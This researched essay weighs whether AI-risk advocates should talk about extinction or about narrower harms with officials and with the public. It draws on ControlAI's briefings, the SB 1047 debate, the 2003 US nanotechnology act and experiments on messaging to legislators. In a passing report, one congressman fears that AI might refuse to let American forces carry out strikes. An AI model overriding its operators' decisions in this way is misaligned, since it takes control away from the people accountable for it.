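# Which Technology Risks Advocates Should Raise with Policymakers and Which with the Public

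## The choice between candid and narrow messages

Advocates are people or groups outside government who try to change policy on a technology because of its risks. They speak both to policymakers (the legislators, ministers, regulators and staff who can affect the rules) and to the general public. They have to decide what to tell each audience, and may tell them different things. Advocates have faced this choice over nanotechnology and climate change. Since about 2023, they have argued about it mainly in relation to artificial intelligence (AI).

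AI makes the choice harder because many of the people who campaign on it worry that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, could cause human extinction if nobody could control it. A candid message names the risk the advocate thinks most serious, which for these advocates is extinction. A narrow message keeps to something smaller. It might concern a near harm, which people can already see or easily picture happening to them, such as losing a job to software. It might propose a narrow safety measure, such as testing, audits or accident reports, which an official can defend without holding any view about extinction. Or it might be a competitiveness message, which presents a policy as good for the country's economy or its position against rivals.

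Suppose an advocate has 45 minutes with a legislator on Tuesday and a newspaper article due by Friday. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, gives British parliamentarians 45-minute briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the usual audience as a member of Parliament (MP) with three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems and hardly any with time to study AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. The advocate could open with her belief that AI could kill everyone, perhaps soon, or she could instead ask for a rule that makes developers report accidents, which the legislator might accept before the meeting ends. The article's readers will never have met her, and they may include the legislator's staff.

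### Which risk, which measure, which audience

An advocate must decide which risk to name, which measure to ask for, and whom to address. People who argue about candour often conflate these decisions, as though an advocate who mentions extinction must also want a ban, and one who wants a modest rule must keep quiet about extinction.

An advocate can describe a large risk without requesting a drastic measure, and can request a drastic measure without describing a large risk. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* prints in full the statement that ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to sign. The statement opens with the warning from scientists and AI company heads about extinction, a very large risk, but ends with a fairly moderate request that the government keep its existing promise to bring in binding regulation of the most powerful systems.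 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar paired a large risk with a large measure in September 2026. Their bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. An advocate could also talk only about a near harm, such as lost jobs, and still call for a halt to AI development.

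Advocates drew opposite lessons about candor from the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) says he had advised the drafters to be much more explicit that AI threatens human extinction. A friend who helped write the bill took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought the bill had failed because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

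A critic argued in the comments under the essay that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and that AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the mild one. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, shaped around the extinction threat, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. As far as he could recall, he had expected that version to be less likely to pass but better for the wider debate. The two disagreed partly about which risk to name, partly about the measure, and partly about the bill's purpose, so one veto cannot fully settle their disagreement.

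The choice of audience also involves more than officials or the public, because different people get access to ministers and to backbench legislators. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) counts at least 530 documented meetings on AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI, which concentrates on backbench MPs and members of the House of Lords. (Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post.) A message that persuades a backbencher may have no effect on a minister who hears from the industry every week. An advocate also cannot keep her audiences separate, because officials read newspapers.

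### Four strategies for two audiences

Leaving the measure aside, there are four main strategies for choosing which risk to raise with each audience. Few people advocate the narrow ones under their own names, and most published accounts of them come from critics. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) recalls that when he was planning ControlAI's campaign, unnamed policy experts warned him that politicians could not hear about extinction, and some recommended "current issues" instead. He also criticizes people who want to raise awareness of AI without mentioning extinction. Soares argues for candor in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He opposes substituting smaller risks for any audience. The case for raising near-term harms with the public comes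 from the study *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, whose message test ranked jobs and children first and existential risk last.

| Strategy | What officials hear | What the public hears | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow to both | Current harms and narrow safety measures | Current harms, with no mention of extinction | Unnamed groups that Alfour criticises |
| Narrow to officials, broad education for the public | Competitiveness and narrow safety measures | How the technology works and the full range of its risks | For officials only: the experts who advised Alfour |
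| Candid to both | Extinction risk | Extinction risk | Soares and Yudkowsky; ControlAI |
| Candid to officials, near harms for the public | Extinction risk | Jobs, children and other near harms | For the public only: *AI risk communication for public mobilization* |

Each strategy assumes something different about how people and governments behave. Staying narrow with everyone makes sense if rules against small harms also help with the large one, or can be expanded into rules that do. Educating the public while reassuring officials makes sense if there is time for voters to learn first and politicians to follow. Being candid with everyone means the advocate doesn't have to reconcile two messages, but both audiences must be willing to hear an alarming claim. Talking to legislators about extinction and to the public about jobs works only if anger over jobs leads to laws that also address superintelligence.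 Soares doubts this. He grants some overlap, but thinks the remedies for deepfakes (AI-made fake images and recordings of real people), or even for AI-assisted bioterrorism, differ considerably from what would stop a race to superintelligence.

### Frame, salience and the Overton window

Three terms from the study of politics come up constantly in this dispute.

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. The drafters of SB 1047 put safety first. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Soares quotes, put national rivalry first when he said that regulation would set the United States behind China. J.D. Vance put competition first when he said that regulation would entrench the big technology companies. An official can see the same yearly safety report as a precaution, a handicap or a favour to incumbents, depending on which frame they have heard.

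Salience is how high the public ranks an issue against others. Gallup measures it by asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In February 2026, 20% of adults named immigration, which ranked second, according to *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* (2026). That was double the 10% that *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026) reports for January. Salience differs from concern. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but the question itself had raised the subject. A person can sincerely express that concern and still vote based on another issue, such as food prices.

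The Overton window is the range of positions a politician can take in public without seeming extreme. Soares reports that members of Congress praised his book privately but that, as of mid-2025, none would endorse it openly. They apparently thought its thesis lay outside the window, whatever they believed themselves. A little over a year later, Sanders and Casar put a ban on superintelligence into a bill.

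It is hard to tell whether the Overton window has moved or people had misjudged where it was. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, as García Martínez recounts. Alfour concludes that the experts had been wrong. A commenter who argued with Soares attributes nearly all of the change in Washington to the improvement in AI itself. On that view, the experts' cautious advice may have been right when they gave it.

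### Why advocates fear dismissal

People who favor caution say that an advocate who names extinction too early may not get another meeting. She is unlikely to find out why, because parliamentarians, as García Martínez notes, are polite and do not tell visitors that an idea is stupid or that the meeting wasted their time. To the advocate, an official who has dismissed her looks much like one who is interested but busy. Advocates can therefore point to few dismissals, but they have good reason to suspect that there were more.

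A wild pitch about AI may also hurt other campaigners, because officials and readers don't always distinguish one campaigner from another and may expect the same from the next. A commenter on Soares's essay says this happens online, where many critics of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety work, believe that its members want attention for a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. The commenter says that people often hear such arguments and have learned to ignore them, and that the belief makes the whole group look manipulative. Soares replies that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is tiny, and that advocates who argue as if it were are doing the harm themselves.

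The third fear is that politicians will come to see AI risk itself as a fringe cause. Even a modest reporting rule may then become awkward to support, because it would associate officials with that cause. A hostile leader can speed this up. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could lead to human extinction, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. His remark shows that a president may dismiss candid warnings, but not that a softer warning would have fared better, since he had also resisted calls from several company heads for more oversight of AI.

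Cautious messages also risk being dismissed. A commenter on the post *AI pause governance advocacy might be net negative* argues that when officials ask for help understanding the problem, an adviser who plays down extinction leaves them less worried and more dismissive. Soares thinks people can tell when a speaker is holding something back. A bill about yearly paperwork seems an odd response to a risk that could kill everyone.

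### Attention, agreement, commitment, law and lower risk

Whether a message "works" depends on the result in question. Five outcomes, from the easiest to the hardest, serve to grade the evidence:

1. **Attention.** The audience hears the message and thinks about it.
2. **Agreement.** People come to believe that the risk is real or that the measure is sensible.
3. **A public commitment.** An official takes a position on the record, by signing a statement, giving a speech or sponsoring a bill.
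4. **An enacted law.** A measure passes and survives any veto.
5. **Lower risk.** The harm becomes less likely than it would otherwise have been.

Policymakers can pay attention to AI without agreeing on what the danger is, so an advocate may find plenty of interest but no support for her bill. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post by the head of a think tank, says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model opened a brief window of attention in 2026 while policymakers went on worrying about "the wrong risks". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that the discussion turned existential at a congressional subcommittee's roundtable on AI that April. But one member was alarmed about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about pornographic fakes, and a third feared that AI might refuse to let American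 forces carry out lethal strikes.

Officials risk nothing by agreeing in private, so the members of Congress who liked Soares's book rank no higher than agreement on the list. A public commitment carries some risk, though how much depends on the wording. ControlAI had 125 signatories by May 2026, by lgonza's count. One sceptic who replied to Alfour looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found only one speaking publicly about superintelligence. The others had either said nothing about AI that the sceptic could find or had talked about deepfakes or data centres. Five MPs are too few to prove much, but the search was sensible because a signature matters mostly for what the signatory does next.

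A law needs a majority, an executive willing to sign it, and enough support to withstand lobbying. Most of the people involved will never have met the advocate. Sanders and Casar have committed themselves about as firmly as legislators can, but their bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on far milder rules. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

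A message that wins more agreement from officials may still produce fewer active allies. Suppose a hundred officials hear a mild pitch, 80 agree with it, and four go on to spend real political effort. Another hundred hear a candid pitch, 30 agree, and ten make the effort. A survey taken after the meetings would favour the mild pitch, but a count of active allies a year later would favour the candid one. Other numbers would reverse this, so advocates can't tell from the survey alone which pitch will produce more active allies.

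A campaign also doesn't have to work through the list in order. Narrow safety measures appeal to advocates because a legislature can enact one even if its members disagree about the risk of extinction or have never considered it. These advocates are betting that a law can reduce the largest risk even if it passes before people agree about that risk.

Whether a law would reduce the danger is the hardest thing to establish, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that it prevented. Soares thinks SB 1047 did somewhere between nothing and real harm, in part because it implied that yearly reports were an adequate answer to the danger. A commenter who defended the bill thinks it would have made an AI takeover less likely. It is equally hard to know whether stronger measures would help. Another participant in that exchange, who puts the chance of disaster nearer 25% than 90%, would not simply call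 for AI development to stop, because a movement to stop it could leave the world worse off in many ways. This participant gave the example of the Iranian leftists, who were right that the Shah's regime had to end but then had to live under the government that replaced it.

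## How nanotechnology advocates were dismissed in Washington

Officials rarely tell advocates that they have been dismissed, but nanotechnology advocates could see it in a 2003 law. The United States Congress authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for research on very small materials and machines, but dropped a study of the ideas of K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the word "nanotechnology" famous and had warned that the technology could run out of control. The case is weaker support than it first appears for keeping quiet about catastrophe, because Congress kept the most alarming part of the subject in the law and cut a more sober part.

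### Molecular manufacturing and grey goo

Chemists usually make things by mixing molecules and letting them collide, but Drexler proposed putting molecules in place mechanically. The machines he imagined, called assemblers, would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot so that it bonded there and nowhere else. By repeating this step enough times, they could build an object large enough to hold, with every atom where the designer wanted it. Drexler later renamed this goal "molecular manufacturing" because companies and scientists had begun to use "nanotechnology" for many other kinds of small-scale work, such as making particles for sunscreen.

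Eric Drexler first published the idea of molecular manufacturing in a scientific journal in 1981, then presented it to a general audience in 1986 in *Engines of Creation*. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, which promoted molecular manufacturing and tried to prepare society for it. His detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992.

"Grey goo" is the nickname for the worst accident readers took from the 1986 book. An assembler that can build complicated objects might be able to build another assembler, and each copy could do the same. If every machine made one copy per hour, a single machine would become more than a million in 20 hours and more than a trillion in 40. If the machines could feed on ordinary matter and nobody could stop them, they might consume everything alive.

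In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had described a "grey goo" disaster because he feared the public would fall for the benefits of nanotechnology, such as a cure for cancer, and ignore the dangers. He expected some discomfort, but did not expect swarms of "nanobugs" to become the main thing people pictured when they heard about advanced nanotechnology.

Other writers spread the picture further. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing, opens with a briefing that discusses two of them. Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) then brought the idea of killer swarms to a wide public.

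### The study that Congress wrote and then removed

The hearing took place on April 9, 2003, while the committee was considering a bill to put the federal nanotechnology program into law. One of the four witnesses, Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a research center on nanotechnology and the environment, worried more about public reaction than about swarms. *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns* reports that she told members fear could bring the young industry "to its knees".

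Peterson, who spoke for Foresight, also put other dangers ahead of grey goo. Her written testimony, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), ranks deliberate abuse as the most serious. Governments might build conventional weapons so fast that arms control broke down, watch whole populations with tiny sensors, or make new weapons that acted like "smart" chemical weapons. The testimony gives runaway copying a couple of sentences under the heading of accidents and compares it to the way bacteria multiply. Peterson still opposed a moratorium because she thought law-abiding countries that waited would hand the lead to others. For the United States and other democracies, she argued, failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

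Her main request was for supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing to present their technical cases to a group of unbiased physicists, who would judge whether it could work. Until somebody settled that, she said, nobody could fund a serious project or usefully study the technology's effects on society.

The House Committee on Science gave her something close to this on May 1. According to its report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Representative David Wu of Oregon proposed a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and Brad Sherman of California proposed a separate safety study that would cover self-replicating machines. The committee adopted both by voice vote but rejected a proposal by Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas to reserve 5% of the money for research on social and ethical effects.

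The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) describes a "spirited debate" about grey goo and quotes Sherman calling the technology "every bit as explosive as nuclear weapons". He made the same comparison on the House floor on May 7, in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), and added that new kinds of intelligence might protect humans, compete with them or keep them as pets. Most of his colleagues talked instead about new cures, research centers in their own districts and a market that the National Science Foundation expected to reach $1 trillion by 2015. The House passed the bill 405 to 19.

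House and Senate negotiators then spent two months on a joint version, which became the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on December 3, 2003. They changed the feasibility study and the safety study in very different ways.

| Subject | House committee's bill, May 2003 | Final act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | A study of molecular manufacturing, with a likely timeframe and research agenda if it proved feasible | A study of "molecular self-assembly" |
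| Self-replicating machines | Part of a safety study due within six years | Part of a study of "responsible development", in a review due by June 2005 |
| Machine intelligence | Attention to "nonhuman intelligence" | Attention to artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" |
| Effects on society | A research program | A research program and a dedicated center |

Self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them, had already been achieved. Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis in 2004, concluded that the new wording had gutted the study, since nobody needed a panel of experts to determine whether an existing process was possible. The National Research Council had to carry out the review, and its *Statement of Task* records that it took its instructions from the act. Its formal question about feasibility therefore concerned self-assembly.

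Sherman's safety study did better. The final act still named self-replicating machines and their release into nature, and negotiators had moved the study's deadline forward by several years. Sherman had made the most frightening speeches in the debate. But when the House approved the compromise in November, the committee's senior Democrat praised him and Bell by name for their work on the societal provisions, according to the Congressional Record's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

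### Who asked for the change

The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies, took some credit at first. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) collected the competing accounts. Nathan Tinker, the group's executive vice president, told a reporter that its leaders had complained to Senator John McCain's staff about a section of the House bill that called for studies of molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines. They wanted the government to back technologies with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so".

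Mark Modzelewski, who ran the NanoBusiness Alliance, ridiculed the suggestion that anyone had plotted to remove the study of molecular nanotechnology (MNT). The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance downplays role in MNT study deletion* reports that the group later played down its part. Neither version deserves complete trust, because lobbyists like to claim victories and dislike blame.

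If Tinker's account is right, the Alliance objected to both studies and got rid of one. The companies certainly feared alarming the public. Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor on Drexler's side, wrote that business people found advanced nanotechnology "spooky" and thought discussing it would frighten customers away from ordinary products. Yet Congress kept the more alarming study. The negotiators removed the one that might have given Drexler's program official standing, and perhaps later a claim on the research budget.

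### Smalley and the frightened children

Drexler's best-known scientific opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In 2000, when the federal program was starting, Smalley said, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology." The next year he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could never work. He said a machine that built things atom by atom would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms, and the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

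Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003, which McCullagh (2003) circulated by email in *Eric Drexler on nanotechnology warnings, "nightmare dreams"*. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would position reactive molecules as enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in living cells) do, without fingers. He also denied that his warnings threatened research, saying he had argued from the beginning that the danger of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. He predicted that Smalley's attempt to calm the public with false claims of impossibility would fail and leave other scientists to face the backlash.

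Drexler and Smalley debated again in *Chemical & Engineering News* on December 1, 2003. By Keiper's account, they mostly talked past each other, and Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of inventing a "monster" that had "scared our children". Keiper, who sympathized with Drexler, thought this was an emotional retreat from a scientific argument.

The line about children cannot have caused the deletion, though people who retell the story can easily confuse the sequence. The House had approved the compromise bill on November 20, eleven days before the exchange appeared. Smalley's earlier attacks might have contributed, since they had been public for three years and he was the kind of scientist whose opinion a congressional aide would respect.

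Smalley also objected to Drexler's assemblers as both frightening and impossible, and the two objections are hard to separate. If assemblers were impossible, fear of them did no good and put funding for useful chemistry at risk. If he had believed they could work, the same fear would have been a reason to investigate them. Sherman reasoned this way when he recalled that Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons only six years before they were used, and said that scientists owed Congress more notice this time.

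### Drexler plays down grey goo

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" argued that molecular manufacturing did not need machines that copied themselves. A fixed factory with tiny parts would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed to build a runaway replicator. Drexler then called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and asked people to focus on research paths and strategic competition instead.

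He wrote that the laws of physics still allowed runaway replication, and that it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. With hindsight, he would have chosen a duller name for it, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have told people sooner to imagine a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as likely as a printer to escape.

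Drexler shifted his emphasis from catastrophe to competitiveness after officials had shut him out, as he acknowledged, but rivalry between nations was already part of the case. He dated his own argument for American research to his 1986 book, and Peterson had warned Congress about losing the race eight months before the act became law. Her appeal did not save the feasibility study. The Alliance also argued from competitiveness, and it was easier to persuade a Senate office with products expected within 15 years than with factories made of molecules.

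Drexler also used "competition" in a darker sense than a senator praising local industry would. He thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies in a world of economic and strategic rivals. He was still giving a warning, but about governments and companies rather than a swarm of nanomachines.

Drexler stopped mentioning grey goo because, he said, researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating designs more than a decade earlier in favor of better ones. He was correcting his message after deciding that the risk was unlikely. The cautious experts who advise AI campaigners are asking them to stay silent about a risk they still believe in, so Drexler's change tells us little about how well such silence works.

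It did not get him a clear hearing, either. A Sydney newspaper reported that he now saw "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that he feared powerful weapons that did not replicate. In January 2004 a report for California's legislature mentioned molecular machines only as "plagues of self-replicating nanobots", according to a Foresight Institute release. Peterson responded by pointing to the promise of clean production and California's head start in design and software. The episode is some of the best evidence for caution in this history, because the frightening image persisted after the proposal it came from had been dropped, and Foresight had to keep arguing against it.

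### Other reasons for the exclusion

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser studied nanotechnology's slow growth alongside cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. He noticed three habits that the two fields shared or provoked in others.

Advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics courted a popular audience before they had done much technical work. This annoyed scientists in neighboring established fields, who saw the newcomers getting attention without compelling evidence and wrongly suspected they were getting a lot of money too. The advocates also dismissed those fields in speech and print, although they needed recruits and grants from them. The established scientists then worked to keep the newcomers out. Cryonics advocates were treated worse. By one cryonicist's account, researchers who studied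 the effects of cold on living tissue repeatedly called them frauds, changed society rules to block new members who supported cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

Muehlhauser says he is very uncertain that these habits made much difference, and he allows that doubts about whether the technologies could work might fully explain the dismissal. His account was quick and contains at least one error. He credits the federal nanotechnology program to President George W. Bush in 2003, but it began under President Clinton.

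Cryonics is still a useful comparison because scientists shut out its supporters even though they promised longer lives and did not warn that their technology might destroy the world. Evidently, a field can be shut out when its supporters campaign to the public, have weak evidence and are rude to researchers in neighboring fields, even if they never talk of catastrophe. Alarm may have made things worse for Drexler, though, since it gave chemists and companies another reason to keep their distance.

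The lack of laboratory results probably did more to get advocates dismissed. David Hughes, who attended a nanotechnology panel in Palo Alto sponsored by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the deadlock in *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin!*. Officials from the federal program said that Drexler could not have money for experiments without a feasibility study, and could not have a feasibility study without experiments. Drexler pointed to the detailed proposal in *Nanosystems* and asked them to fund some basic research. Hughes openly sided with him and found the officials' reasoning absurd. Their reasoning was circular, but they were also objecting to a lack of evidence, and describing the dangers more mildly would not have answered that objection.

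Hughes thought fear played a part. He believed the officials avoided any research that might set off a public outcry, and he mentioned grey goo, new weapons and economic upheaval. This was his own reading of their motives, and he quoted no official who admitted it.

Several groups also had a financial reason to prefer a narrow definition of the field. Annual funding requests for the program had grown from $464 million for 2001 to $849 million for 2004, and chemists, materials scientists and young companies were already working on things they could show to visitors. A favorable verdict on molecular manufacturing would have given them a much more ambitious competitor for that money.

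Drexler's popular book, *Engines of Creation*, is harder to judge because it also helped create the interest that led to funding for everyone else's work. Keiper argued that lawmakers approved the money because they believed in Drexler's revolutionary version of nanotechnology, whatever the program actually funded. He quoted Representative Michael Burgess of Texas, who looked forward to moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Without the book, fewer chemists might have been angry, but the program that excluded Drexler might also have been smaller.

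### How far the nanotechnology case applies to AI

Sherman's warnings went surprisingly far on the scale of outcomes set out earlier, which runs from gaining attention to lowering risk. Congress paid attention, at least one member committed himself publicly, and Congress passed a law that addressed the concern about self-replicating machines. The law ordered only a study, and nobody can say that it made the world safer. Still, this case refutes the claim that legislators will never act on talk of catastrophe, because Congress took a small step while most of its members were thinking about jobs and markets.

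One case cannot show how often candor backfires. Alarm, missing experiments, a popular book and competition for money all coincided, and there is no similar advocate who kept quiet about grey goo to compare with Drexler, so the effect of his candor can't be separated from the rest. The documents also don't show how many officials privately dismissed the whole subject as silly. The votes show only what members accepted in a bill they mostly wanted for other reasons.

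The comparison with AI is weakest on feasibility. Drexler asked officials to worry about a machine that nobody had built and that a Nobel laureate in chemistry called impossible. Superintelligence does not exist yet either, but officials can use its predecessors on their phones. Scientists and heads of AI companies have also signed the warning about extinction, so an official who wants to dismiss it has to explain why the people building the technology are worried.

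The lobbying is easier to generalize to other cases. The NanoBusiness Alliance had to reach a senator's staff late in the negotiations with a simple argument about returns on investment, and it could do this without joining the scientific debate. Few members of Congress had heard of nanotechnology before that year. Foresight had testified publicly and at length in April, but the change that hurt it came months later, in private bargaining over the final text.

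## Whether competitiveness arguments win officials over

The nanotechnology companies that lobbied Senator McCain's staff talked about products and markets, and Drexler later put strategic competition ahead of grey goo. AI advocates who use a competitiveness message hope for the kind of hearing the companies got. They attach a safety request to a goal the official already holds, so the official can grant the request without believing anything new about the danger.

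Suppose a senator wants American companies to sell more AI abroad and has thought little about the risk of human extinction. An advocate who wants independent testing of powerful models could tell her that foreign banks and hospitals will buy American systems sooner if a trusted body has tested them. The senator can then support testing as an export policy and defend her vote to constituents in terms she already uses.

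A competitiveness argument works only if officials care more about money or national rivalry than about the other reasons an advocate could give. They must also believe that the safety measure serves competitiveness, and keep believing it after a lobbyist argues that the measure would harm it. Researchers have run experiments on what catches legislators' attention. The evidence on whether officials stay persuaded comes from political history, and it is less favorable to the competitiveness argument.

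### Rivalry and ethics in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, Schiff and Schiff (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023) tested different ways of presenting AI to American state legislators. They worked with an AI think tank to email nearly every state legislative office, more than 7,300 in all, and randomly assigned each office one of six messages.

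Each message combined one of three kinds of content with one of two frames. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background about the think tank and a link to its website. The frame presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff describe another in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

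Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar that December. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information and 34% higher among those that received a story, and the researchers judged the two about equally effective. They found no difference in engagement between the ethics emails and the competition emails in either party.

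This result doesn't support the assumption that officials will open only messages about China or the economy. It doesn't support the opposite assumption either, since the competition emails did just as well.

The researchers measured only attention and did not ask anyone to support a bill. They also did not compare competitiveness arguments with arguments about extinction. Their ethics emails dealt with social harms such as a wrongful arrest, which legislators can easily picture and are unlikely to dismiss as science fiction.

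The emails also date from 2021, which is old for AI politics. Legislators in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more than those in other states, so some of the interest may have come from novelty, which has since faded. Party loyalties may also matter more now. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to find out how an issue that at first looked bipartisan becomes partisan. A message about rivalry or ethics that interested both parties equally in 2021 could now associate its sender with one party.

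A better argument for the competitiveness message comes from what officials did after they had paid attention. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* examined how the federal government's AI agenda took shape and found that policymakers paid a striking amount of attention to ethics. But they paid little attention to particular events or statistics about social harm compared with economic and geopolitical ones, and their broad ethical statements often led to no specific policy. Officials may therefore find ethics interesting and still act on economics. Schiff offers other explanations, though. Ethical remedies may have been technically difficult or politically unacceptable, and some agencies had limited room to act in their own sectors, obstacles that a different frame would not remove.

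### What moved legislators on other subjects

Economic arguments may also appeal to fewer officials than say they value them. In earlier surveys, state legislators rated economic evidence as very important in material on mental health and addiction, and Republicans rated it higher than Democrats did. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested whether legislators' behaviour matched these ratings. In spring 2021 they sent state legislators two emails about child maltreatment, the first of which reached 6,509 legislators. One version gave figures for the legislator's own state, including what maltreatment cost its public services. A second gave the state figures without the costs, and a third gave only national figures.

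Legislators or their staff opened the first email in 22.8% of cases when it mentioned economic costs, compared with 18.5% for the national version and 14.9% for the state version without costs. The whole gain over the national version came from Democrats, who opened 28.4% of the emails with costs and 19.3% of the national ones. Republicans had said they valued economic evidence most, but they opened the two versions at about the same rate (17.4% with costs and 17.8% for the national version).

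Even the gain among Democrats calls for caution. The researchers assigned whole states to each version so that colleagues would not compare different emails, which left only 50 units to randomize. When they allowed for legislators in the same state tending to behave alike, the overall advantage of the economic version was no longer statistically significant. That advantage was also limited to opening the email. Only 3.2% of recipients clicked through to the policy brief after the first email, with no difference between versions. If Schiff and Schiff's baseline had been that low, their 34% increase would have meant about one more office in every hundred.

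Legislators can respond to a plain account of what a bill does. In an interview in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022), the political scientist Adam Zelizer described working as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature. In 2015 he met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator, who received a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion. For roughly every 20 legislators he briefed, one more signed on as a co-sponsor.

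Zelizer measured co-sponsorship, a public commitment that means much more than a click. He repeated the experiment in 2016 in the same legislature, where members shared offices, and estimated that a briefing affected an office mate about 60% as much as it affected the person he briefed. From his desk in the shared room, he had noticed that the assistants talked to each other all day.

Veterans' bills are an easy case, and Zelizer expected less spillover on contested subjects, where legislators already know more. One of his examples is a bill that would have let students training as military officers keep a state scholarship for longer. It would have helped soldiers, students and colleges, but it failed because it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars. An AI bill that adds costs for some of the richest companies in the world will face stronger opposition. Zelizer also did not compare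 frames, so his briefings don't show whether an advocate should mention China. They do suggest that she can win a few co-sponsors just by turning up and explaining the bill.

Officials also seem willing to accept evidence that doesn't suit their party. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, some more comfortable for Republicans and others for Democrats. In both cases, officials' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence. This weakens one argument for using a competitiveness message, that officials will reject any fact that doesn't fit a goal they already hold. But experts largely agreed on the findings Lee used. Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause extinction, so an advocate can't present a number for it in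 the same way.

Advocates also can't assume that a message the public likes will work on legislators. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested arguments for affordable childcare on 623 state legislators in late 2019. One group read a straightforward case for the policy. A second read the same case within a story about a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. A third read both, with the story shortened, and a fourth read nothing.

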